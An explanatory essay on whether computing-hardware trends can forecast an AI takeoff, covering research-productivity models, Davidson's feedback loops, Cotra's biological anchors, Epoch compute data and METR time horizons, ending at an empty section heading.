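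Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools to make itself better at building tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, years ahead of everyone else. If better tools quickly led to still better ones, the team should have kept pulling ahead, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

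Yudkowsky answered that the feedback in Engelbart's case was too weak. Engelbart's tools made his team only slightly better at inventing the next tools, and he "wasn't running on his own chips". This answer fits the theory, but it would be more convincing if Yudkowsky could say how strong the feedback has to be. Hanson pressed him on this point and said he couldn't see how to apply the distinction outside a very simple model.

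In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky describes the disagreement as between the outside view and the Lucas critique. Forecasters who take the outside view prefer measurable quantities, such as transistors per chip, and nobody had measured the "difficulty" his own argument relied on. Those who follow the Lucas critique look for causes that would stay the same if the engineers changed. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

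His best reply is that people who take the outside view choose different comparisons. Kurzweil compares the arrival of superintelligence with recent decades of Moore's law, which implies no change of pace. Hanson compares it with the arrival of farming and industry, which implies a jump of 60-fold or more. An online commenter compared it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have so far always been wrong, implying that superintelligence won't arrive at all. Choosing between these comparisons requires an explanation that involves causes.

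### Faster than what?

If thinking is one of the things that slows chip research, and AI can do it faster, chips should improve faster than they would have without AI. The replies to Yudkowsky weaken this part of his argument the least. It doesn't depend on uploads or an endless exponential trend, and Hanson's method suggests the same conclusion.

Neither side has good support for a number. The figures of 26 and 36 months assume that only thinking takes time. Hanson's range comes from two jumps in the growth of the whole economy, and chips may not improve in proportion to the economy. A better estimate would require knowing how long each generation of chips waits for people to think, for computers to finish simulations and for factories to install machines. Manufacturers could record this for human engineers today, although the proportions would change as AI took over more of the work.

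AI could also speed up chip research without making progress faster than the old trend. Suppose human engineers had come to need four years for each doubling, and AI then made progress twice as fast. The doubling time would return to two years, and on a logarithmic plot the years with AI would run parallel to the old line. Someone looking at the plot might conclude that AI had made no difference.

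## What do models of the drivers predict for an AI takeoff?

Economists have a formula that predicts chip progress from two of its causes, the amount of research and the difficulty of the next improvement, rather than by extending the past curve. Forecasters can estimate the formula's parameters from the history of chips, then replace the human researchers in it with AI. For a wide range of parameter values, the formula predicts explosive growth, though this result depends heavily on what the formula leaves out.

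### From research to progress

The economist Charles Jones introduced the formula in 1995 for technology in general. Applied to chips, it is

dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1−β),

where A is chip performance, R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers contribute. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ = 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β, as in Nintil's formula, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and β = 0 means that they don't. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the two effects "stepping on toes" and "fishing out".

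Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of performance, k × R^λ × A^(−β). This stays constant only if the growth in research exactly offsets the growing difficulty, which requires

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R.

Bloom and colleagues found that chip density grew about 35% a year while research effort grew 6.8% a year, which puts the ratio λ/β at about 5. Using this ratio for performance assumes that performance rises in proportion to density, which has been less true since Dennard scaling ended.

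We can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from a steady trend. Both λ = 1 with β = 0.2 and λ = 0.5 with β = 0.1 fit the record. Doubling effort doubles the pace of progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5.

### When the chips do the research

Suppose that AI takes over all chip research and runs on the chips it improves. If the chips get twice as good, the same number of chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, and A measured relative to its starting level, the formula becomes

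dA/dt = 0.35 × A^1.8.

Each doubling of performance then doubles the research effort and makes the next doubling about 15% harder, so each doubling takes 1.15/2, or 0.575, times as long as the last. The first takes 18 months, the second 10 and the third 6. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to 1/(0.8 × 0.35), or about 3.6 years, after which performance is infinite.

The table repeats the calculation for smaller values of λ, with β reduced to keep the ratio at 5.

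| λ | β | First doubling | Fourth doubling | Performance becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 18 months | 3 months | 3.6 years |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 21 months | 9 months | 7.1 years |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 22 months | 15 months | 14.3 years |

All three rows fit the history of chips equally well, but the time until the infinity ranges over a factor of four. The first doubling would not help much in telling them apart, because it takes 18 to 22 months in all three, compared with 24 on the old trend.

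Whether progress accelerates depends on whether λ is larger than β. The constant k, which reflects researchers' initial productivity, affects the speed of progress but not whether it accelerates. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which progress can be fast without being self-reinforcing, and can become self-reinforcing before anyone sees it accelerate.

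### Why few people expect the infinity

In the first row of the table, chips take three years to become ten times as good. They become a thousand times as good only five days before the infinity. No one could build a chip factory in those five days, let alone the many generations of factories that the formula would require.

According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, probably no one working on such models expects a real infinity, and a minimum generation time would prevent one. The generation time is the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who, like Yudkowsky's uploads, run on ever faster computers and fit infinitely many doublings of speed into a few years. But if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many trips around the loop fit into any finite period. Each trip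 makes a finite improvement, so the total stays finite however large the improvements are.

Shrinking generation times don't guarantee that progress becomes infinite in a finite time. If the loops take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows without limit and the infinity never arrives. If they take 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it arrives after about 1.64 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same difference between a quadratic speed-up of computers, which would produce an infinity, and a linear one, which would not.

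If each generation takes some minimum time and each loop brings a fixed percentage improvement, growth settles into a new, faster exponential. For example, if no doubling in the first row could take less than six months, performance would rise about 20-fold in 3.6 years, compared with 3.5-fold on the old trend. Without that minimum, performance would become infinite by the end of the same period.

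Some of the slowest improvement cycles in AI development are in chipmaking. Redesigning the software around an AI model can take seconds and improving how developers train it takes months, but developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest chip features, could take decades. A new chip design that uses an existing manufacturing process avoids part of this delay, but a new process may need new machines and a new factory.

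The formula also assumes that research effort consists entirely of thought. Suppose instead that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research and that equipment and materials stay fixed. If inputs can replace one another fairly easily, R then grows as A^0.6. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the predicted infinity comes after 7.1 years instead of 3.6. Even this favors a fast takeoff, because it assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment. If every experiment requires a batch of test chips, ten times as many researchers may run no more experiments, because they have to wait for the chips.

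Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* roughly estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year between starting a project and using it. It projects a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030 if past growth continues, but around 2035 after allowing for longer lead times.

### Davidson's compute-centred model

In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published a model of AI takeoff in which hardware was one of several things that AI could improve. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* explain how the model works. An AI's capability depends on the effective compute used to train it, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. A more capable AI can do more tasks, which attracts investment and speeds up hardware research. That research makes computing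 cheaper, so developers can train a still more capable AI.

Davidson included a delay of about one year between improving a chip and being able to use it. This is an average over improvements that need a new factory and those that don't. Even after the delay, manufacturers would need months or years to produce enough of the new chips to make up much of the world's computing power. One year might also be too short in a takeoff, because the companies that make chipmaking machines might first have to build new factories of their own.

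According to Scott Alexander's summary, *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Davidson's model predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Alexander compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but the descent is fast and frightening.

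### Three feedback loops

In later work with the research organisation Forethought, Davidson distinguished three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods and other software. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and the lithography-machine maker ASML. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build the factories and the chips.

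*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how many times each technology doubles when the total research put into it doubles. This number is the same as the ratio λ/β, and progress accelerates if it is above 1.

| Loop | Estimated ratio | Chance that this loop alone accelerates progress |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 | 50% |
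| Chip technology | about 4, before a further reduction for physical limits | 65% |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% |

They add the ratios when several loops operate together, which raises the estimated chance of acceleration to 75% for software and chip technology combined and 90% for all three loops. These estimates exclude delays from regulation and other human causes.

The estimate for chip technology starts at 5, taken from Davidson's earlier work on computing operations per dollar. Davidson and colleagues multiply it by 60% to count only thinking, which gives 3. They then double it to 6, because better chips allow developers to train more capable AI as well as run more copies. They reduce it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have gone, and a little further because experts think the current way of making chips is approaching its limits. Each adjustment has a sensible reason,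 but its size is largely a guess, and they call the work a rough research note.

By these estimates, research has paid off better in chips than in software. Epoch's estimates for particular kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for problem-solving programs. But the ratio doesn't measure how long each loop takes. The chip technology loop could be more likely to accelerate and still take years to start, while a software improvement might be in use the same month. Davidson and colleagues classify chip technology as virtual because it consists of research and design. This classification fits circuit diagrams better than new lithography machines, which can't improve chips until they are built and installed in a factory.

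The loops can also reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both the exchange of improvements between research fields and the extra research that a richer economy can pay for. In a simple simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and output still becomes infinite within six years. A small contribution from AI to chip research may therefore matter if software is improving quickly at the same time. The earlier objection applies to the infinite output here too, because each cycle of a real feedback loop takes some minimum time.

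### Is AI already speeding itself up?

As Tyler pointed out to Yudkowsky, computers already help to design better computers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions chip-design tools as an ordinary case of technological feedback. It suggests that AI software may differ because AI takes over a growing share of the research, so each advance speeds up more of the work. The same would apply to chips if AI took over a growing share of chip engineering.

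Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 on AI's contribution to research comes from software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several measurements. Technical workers in one survey estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Staff at the AI company Anthropic estimated a roughly fourfold gain from its Claude Mythos Preview model. Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But a 2025 study of experienced programmers found that AI slowed them down. People can overestimate their own gains, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. None of these figures measures how much AI helps people design circuits or develop manufacturing processes.

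Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the feedback in AI research is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with no increase in staff or computing power. In their model, this happens if

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1.

The return to research is again λ/β. They estimate it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. They use 6.5 for the third factor, so the index rises about 4.5 points each time algorithmic efficiency doubles. The condition then holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

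To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI gave researchers no benefit at the start and made them four times as productive at the end, their productivity rose by about 9% per point. That is below 15%, so they conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself. They consider the fourfold figure too high, and it describes people's productivity, which is only part of research effort. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they think the benefit per point has been rising.

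The comparison is sensitive to the first factor, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates as high as tenfold. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. With an estimate of 2.5-fold for training the largest models, the threshold rises to 18%. In a research note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, two people who worked on the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

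Cunningham and colleagues leave hardware research for later work, but the same formula can be applied to chips. With a return to research of 5, and assuming that extra computing power raises capability as much as better algorithms do, each point on the index would have to raise chip research effort by only about 3%. This threshold looks much easier to meet than 15%. But surveys of programmers cannot show whether AI meets it, and the calculation leaves out the years it takes to manufacture new chips and install them in data centres.

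### Does falling research productivity prevent a takeoff?

The philosopher Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that new ideas become harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. Thorstad cites the 18-fold fall in research productivity behind Moore's law and argues that AIs doing research would probably face the same decline, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in whoever works on it. Even a slow decline would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

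The takeoff calculation already includes this decline. When λ = 1 and β = 0.2, research productivity falls 13% with every doubling of performance, about as much as it did for human engineers. Their productivity fell 18-fold over 43 years, and AI's would fall that far in less than four years. Progress still accelerates, because each doubling of performance doubles the research effort available, while the next doubling needs only 15% more effort. Progress would slow down only if each doubling took more than twice as much effort as the one before.

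Thorstad also points out, correctly, that research effort rose steeply while Moore's law continued. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had assumed that effort stayed roughly constant, which means β = 0 in the formula. But correcting this assumption only raises β from 0 to 0.2, which lowers the exponent of A from 2 to 1.8. If growth starts at 35% a year, A then reaches infinity after 3.6 years instead of 2.9.

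Thorstad also argues that computing power has grown exponentially while performance in chess, Go and weather prediction has improved only linearly, so more computing might add little intelligence. Part of this contrast comes from the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithms of playing strength, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. The takeoff calculation also doesn't require each AI to become more intelligent, since better chips can run more copies of the same one. But the extra copies have to be useful, and λ is small if they mostly repeat one another's work.

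Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. Bottlenecks would limit how much AI could speed up research, as they would for Yudkowsky's uploads. This limit would rule out infinite progress but not a large advance. Suppose effective research effort jumps to ten times its starting level and stays there. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, chips would improve about 100,000-fold in 13 years before growth fell back to 35% a year. On the old trend, they would improve about 90-fold in the same period.

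Physical limits would probably interrupt such an advance. Raising density 100,000-fold on a flat chip would require transistors about 300 times narrower, and according to Thorstad, the best existing ones are only about ten atoms wide. Chips could still improve in other ways, such as by stacking transistors in layers or using less energy to move data. But the past returns to shrinking transistors are poor evidence about the returns to those methods.

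### Are λ and β more stable than the curve?

The formula has more of what Haavelmo called autonomy than a straight line on a logarithmic plot does, because it allows for changes in research effort. But λ and β are also fitted to past data, from human engineers working mostly on silicon chips, and a takeoff could change both parameters.

The value of λ depends on who does the research. Thousands of copies of one AI might all have the same ideas, which would make λ smaller than it is for people. They might also share results instantly and divide the work without meetings, which would make it larger. The history of chips can't show which effect would be larger. Even estimating λ for human researchers from that history requires a separate estimate of β.

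The ratio λ/β also depends on what one measures. Bloom and colleagues' alternative estimates of industry-wide effort put it between 4.6 and 7.3, well above 1. The margin is much smaller for the cost of a transistor, which fell about 18% a year in the decade before 2015. Nintil's figures for TSMC and the equipment makers imply that their research effort grew about 10% a year between 1995 and 2015, which gives a ratio of about 1.9. If only 60% of research is thinking, the ratio falls to about 1.1, barely enough for acceleration. This is only a rough check, because the two growth rates cover different periods. It may also be too favourable, because the ratio of growth rates equals λ/β only while growth is steady, and overstates the return to research when growth is slowing.

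The return to research can also fall because AI improves only part of a technology. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" in which AI rapidly improves one component until another limits overall progress. For example, if a chip spends half its time calculating and half waiting for data from memory, even infinitely fast calculation would only double its speed. Measurements taken early in the spurt would show a high return, with no sign that it was about to fall.

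For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that the strength of the feedback stays constant. They try to estimate its current value, which can show whether progress is accelerating now but not how long the acceleration will last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Runaway growth depends on how capability and progress are related over the whole future, so measurements over a limited range can't confirm it or rule it out.

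A takeoff would also make chips reach any physical limit sooner. If the limit is 1,000 times their present performance, chips would reach it in about 20 years on the old trend, but in about three and a half years in the AI calculation with λ = 1.

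## Can hardware trends tell us when, or how gradually, powerful AI arrives?

Forecasting AI from hardware takes two steps. The forecaster first extends the trend in computing power to estimate how much will be available in a given year, and then judges what an AI could do with it. Forecasters have decades of data for the first step, but until recently almost their only guide to the second was a comparison with the human brain.

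### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second.

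Moravec checked the figure against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He estimated that it had a thirtieth of a brain's power, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This is a weak check, because a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled how his forecasts had changed over the years.

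| Date of forecast | Operations per second needed | Expected hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips in about ten years, given a project on the scale of Apollo |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer in about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

He may have remembered his past predictions too favorably. His 1978 article, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, suggested that machines could reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

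The hundredfold rise in the requirement explains only part of the delay. Moravec had found that transistors became 100 times cheaper every decade, so the rise should have added about ten years. Most of the rest came from lower spending on each machine. From the 1950s until around 1990, better chips made AI research cheaper without giving each researcher more computing power. Researchers' computers stayed at about a million instructions per second, while the price of such a machine fell from a million dollars to tens of thousands.

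Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he expected a $10 million supercomputer to perform 10 trillion operations per second before 2010, and Virginia Tech built one for about $6 million in 2004. Humanlike AI did not follow, but Moravec hadn't expected it to at once, because he thought nobody would use a machine costing millions to imitate one person. He did claim, however, that AI improves as fast as researchers' computers do. In a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Hanson asked whose computers he meant. If the median researcher's machine sets the pace, Hanson pointed out, then giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would speed up the field.

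Others used the same method with different numbers. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) combined estimates of the brain's processing power with hardware trends to argue that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century. Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. NVIDIA's B200 reached that speed in 2024, if one counts 4-bit operations, but it costs far more than $1,000. If computing power doubles every 18 months to two years, a 200-fold difference in the brain estimate shifts the predicted date by 11 to 15 years.

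### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the most detailed forecast of this kind. Moravec had estimated the computing needed to run a mind, whereas Cotra estimated the training compute needed to produce a "transformative" AI model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and "transformative" means having an impact at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution.

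Nobody knew how much training compute such a model would need, so Cotra took six guesses from biology, called "anchors", and weighted each one. Epoch AI summarizes them as follows.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computing as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
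| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that every anchor is too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had the computing power of a nematode worm.

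The hardware trend enters through a second calculation:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Together, these rates increase effective compute about 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most compute-intensive language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. Starting from that level, effective compute growing 2.5-fold a year would reach the medium-horizon anchor in about 29 years, in 2049. Cotra's full calculation, which also included a faster build-up before 2025 and ceilings on each trend, gave a median of 2052.

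The anchors span 13 powers of ten. At Cotra's rates, it would take 33 years to get from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor, which is longer than the roughly 30 years between the 2020 estimate and its median date. Even an accurate extrapolation of chip prices could do little to reduce that uncertainty. The full distribution put the chance of transformative AI at 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the 2020 estimate as about 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

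*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* reports that Cotra spent most of her time on the anchors and relatively little on prices, spending and algorithms. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

### Three factors, one graph

Yudkowsky's 2021 reply, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked the second step. It argued that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Only the first can be graphed, and ignorance of either of the others makes the predicted date unreliable, however carefully someone has measured the first.

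Yudkowsky also rejects using the brain to estimate how much computation powerful AI will need. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one concludes that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy too differently for the comparison to help. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that people take the computation comparison seriously only because they know less about the brain's computation than about its energy use.

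Cotra had allowed for growing knowledge by including a term for algorithmic efficiency. Yudkowsky replied that if better algorithms halve the computing needed every two to three years, then the methods of 2006 should have needed only 8 to 16 times as much computing as DeepMind's AlphaGo to play Go as well as it did in 2016. He found this absurd. Researchers had switched to methods that use computing in a new way, and he expected them to switch again well before 2050.

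The essay is a dialogue in which Yudkowsky wrote the lines for both Moravec and Open Philanthropy. The Moravec character predicts strong AI around 2010, but readers who checked *Mind Children* found that it forecasts supercomputer hardware for that date and humanlike machines some decades later.

The researcher Carl Shulman thought the dialogue unfair to Moravec and defended the approach. He argued that progress in AI comes from computing, human labour and time, and that computing had grown by many powers of ten while labour had grown by only a few. Forecasters should therefore model computing most carefully, though it isn't the only cause. Shulman accepted that AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts and that the end of Dennard scaling had surprised both Moravec and Kurzweil. But an AI boom had arrived that depended on enormous amounts of computing, at roughly the scale Moravec had indicated.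 Shulman also concluded that if investment is carrying computing rapidly through the range where powerful AI seems plausible, the chance of success is concentrated in those years and falls afterwards if growth stalls, which a simple extension of the trend would miss.

Yudkowsky's Go example still needs an answer, because no amount of computing would have turned the chatbots of the 1960s into GPT-3. Other participants in the same discussion suggested that each method improves with more computing only over a limited range, which new methods extend. If so, hardware can drive most of the measured progress, but whether anyone can use that hardware depends on the algorithms available. A multiplier such as "twice as efficient every two to three years" is then a surface regularity too, because it holds only while researchers keep finding the next method in time.

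### Which inputs held

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander compared Cotra's assumptions with what happened, using a report card by John Crox and data from Epoch. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computing were close, but the estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low. The computing needed to reach the same result fell by a factor of about three each year, while Cotra had assumed a factor of about 1.3. Cotra also left out the length of training runs, which had been growing.

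Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, faster than the 3.6-fold Cotra and Davidson had expected. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. At 10.7-fold a year, an AI model would reach the medium-horizon anchor in 2031, about 11 years after GPT-3. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's later version of the forecasting model, the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

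Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress mainly from one study of image recognition. The study found that the computing researchers needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years, reasoning that a broad capability would improve more slowly than performance on a narrow benchmark. Even the unadjusted rate is only a 1.7-fold improvement a year. Later research found that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and matching an old image classifier is easy. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained at the time that an elaborate model could depend on one or two parameters that its author had barely studied. His main target was the assumption about Moore's law, which turned out to matter little, and he mentioned algorithms almost as an aside.

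Alexander is impressed that correcting one or two inputs fixes the forecast. But human-level AI in Cotra's sense hasn't arrived, so the corrected date of 2030 agrees only with the current forecasts of other people, who have seen the same recent progress. Cotra's inputs have now been tested, but the only anchors tested so far are the shortest ones, which Alexander considers ruled out.

In a published rebuttal, one critic argues that Alexander is not critical enough of the method. The critic attributes much of the recent acceleration to test-time compute, the computing a model uses while working out an answer. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Developers had found another way to turn computing into capability, as Yudkowsky had said they would. The critic also objects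 to the averaging, which helps when several sound methods each give a noisy answer, but not when the guesses have no connection to the quantity being estimated. The critic thinks the nematodes should have been a warning of this.

Alexander counts test-time compute as a real change of pace in 2024, but too small to be the new paradigm Yudkowsky had predicted. One reader of the rebuttal argued that the gain was partly a one-off, because letting a model think longer and longer soon costs more than hiring a person. Both sides can claim some support, because the change hardly affects a calculation that spans twelve powers of ten, yet it sped up progress without appearing in any of the trends Cotra had extended.

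### How much of the curve is money?

Because the anchors are so uncertain, the argument for early dates depends mostly on the growth of training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts that growth at 4.8-fold a year since 2020 for the leading models. This is much faster than Moore's law, and better chips account for only a minor part of it.

Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, to using more chips (48% for the five largest models at any time) and about a third to longer training runs. By subtraction, faster chips account for roughly a quarter. These shares come from slightly different samples and don't fit together exactly. For example, runs have become 1.4 times longer each year, which would explain about a fifth of a 4.8-fold annual increase rather than a third.

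About three quarters of the growth in the performance of leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025 came from spending more. In Epoch's data on over 500 AI supercomputers, which Human Progress quotes, the leading machines' performance grew 2.5-fold a year over that period, while their hardware cost doubled every year. Performance per dollar therefore rose only 1.25-fold a year, doubling about every three years. Power use also doubled every year.

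The next table shows how fast training compute would grow if parts of this growth stopped. It multiplies the yearly growth in hardware spending, performance per dollar and the length of training runs.

| Case | Spending | Performance per dollar | Length of runs | Training compute per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rates continue | 2× | 1.25× | 1.4× | 3.5× | 1.8 years |
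| Runs stop getting longer | 2× | 1.25× | 1× | 2.5× | 2.5 years |
| Spending then grows 20% a year | 1.2× | 1.25× | 1× | 1.5× | 5.7 years |
| Spending stops growing | 1× | 1.25× | 1× | 1.25× | 10 years |

The first row is close to the 3.6-fold growth in Crox's report card. It is lower than 4.8-fold, possibly because developers also gave individual training runs a larger share of their chips.

Training runs will probably stop getting longer first. A developer who trains for too long ends up with a model built on outdated chips and methods, and Epoch estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. On the current trend, training runs for the leading models would reach that length around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). Developers could compensate by buying chips faster or by spreading one run over several sites, as they already have for some of the largest models.

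Finance also limits how long these trends can continue, though less tightly. If the trend to 2025 continued, the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI notes that yearly investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion. Five more doublings would bring it to $32 trillion, about the size of the American economy. No industry can double its spending every year for long unless its revenue doubles too. Total investment could exceed Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP without contradicting her, because she meant that ceiling for a single training run.

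The 2030 machine would also need 9 gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) gives about 946 megawatts for the largest site in operation, which is on or slightly ahead of the path to 9 gigawatts. Chip supply has been a tighter constraint in some cases. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, manufacturers in 2025 ran short of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but had enough processor dies. Forecasts that count transistors would not capture such a shortage.

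Final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research computing, so these runs could grow for a while even if total spending didn't. If final runs use a quarter of a company's research computing, for instance, giving them all of it allows two more doublings. After that, they can grow only as fast as the company's supply of chips.

Trends in training compute have changed pace before. Epoch AI found that growth slowed once models needed more than about 10^22 operations. This may be because developers had to build large dedicated clusters instead of using small ones, though Epoch isn't confident of that explanation. Its trend line also leaves out two versions of AlphaGo, which used so much compute that they alone would bend the line. OpenAI published a much steeper trend in 2018, and Epoch reports evidence that it was already breaking down at the time.

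### Time horizons

Forecasters can now compare trends in the inputs to AI with a measure of its capability. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this "time horizon" had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A forecast that extends the trend depends on which of these rates it uses. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon after a year would be about 58 hours at the 196-day rate and about 275 hours at the 89-day rate.

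Recent models are also too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) treats values above 16 hours as unreliable because the suite has too few tasks that long, and it puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It is therefore hard to tell from this measure whether the trend has continued since. The Wharton team fitted an S-curve instead, but Alexander lists its forecast among the failures.

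The horizon has been doubling faster since 2024, but growth in training compute has not sped up. This fits the view that test-time compute and new training methods caused the faster doubling. Both need chips, so a slowdown in computing would probably slow the horizon's growth too. How much it would slow depends on whether algorithmic progress also relies on computing, which it may, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

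Suppose the horizon depends only on the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and doubles every four months while compute grows 3.6-fold a year and efficiency triples each year. Suppose compute growth then falls to 1.5-fold a year, as in the third row of the table above. If algorithms keep improving at the same pace, the horizon's doubling time rises to about six months. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth, it rises to almost 13 months. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours would take 14 months at the old pace, 21 months in the first case and about three and a half years in the second.

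A longer horizon doesn't necessarily make an AI more useful, either. The horizon is based on succeeding half the time at tasks that a program can score, and that success may not carry over to work where mistakes are serious and nobody has defined the goal. Alexander reports that the forecasting group AI Futures guesses AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months for serious self-improvement, with the warning that the corresponding number on METR's chart could be quite different. Estimating the consequences of a given capability is still a matter of judgement, even though the conversion from computing to capability has become partly measurable.

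### Does a smooth input make a smooth takeoff?

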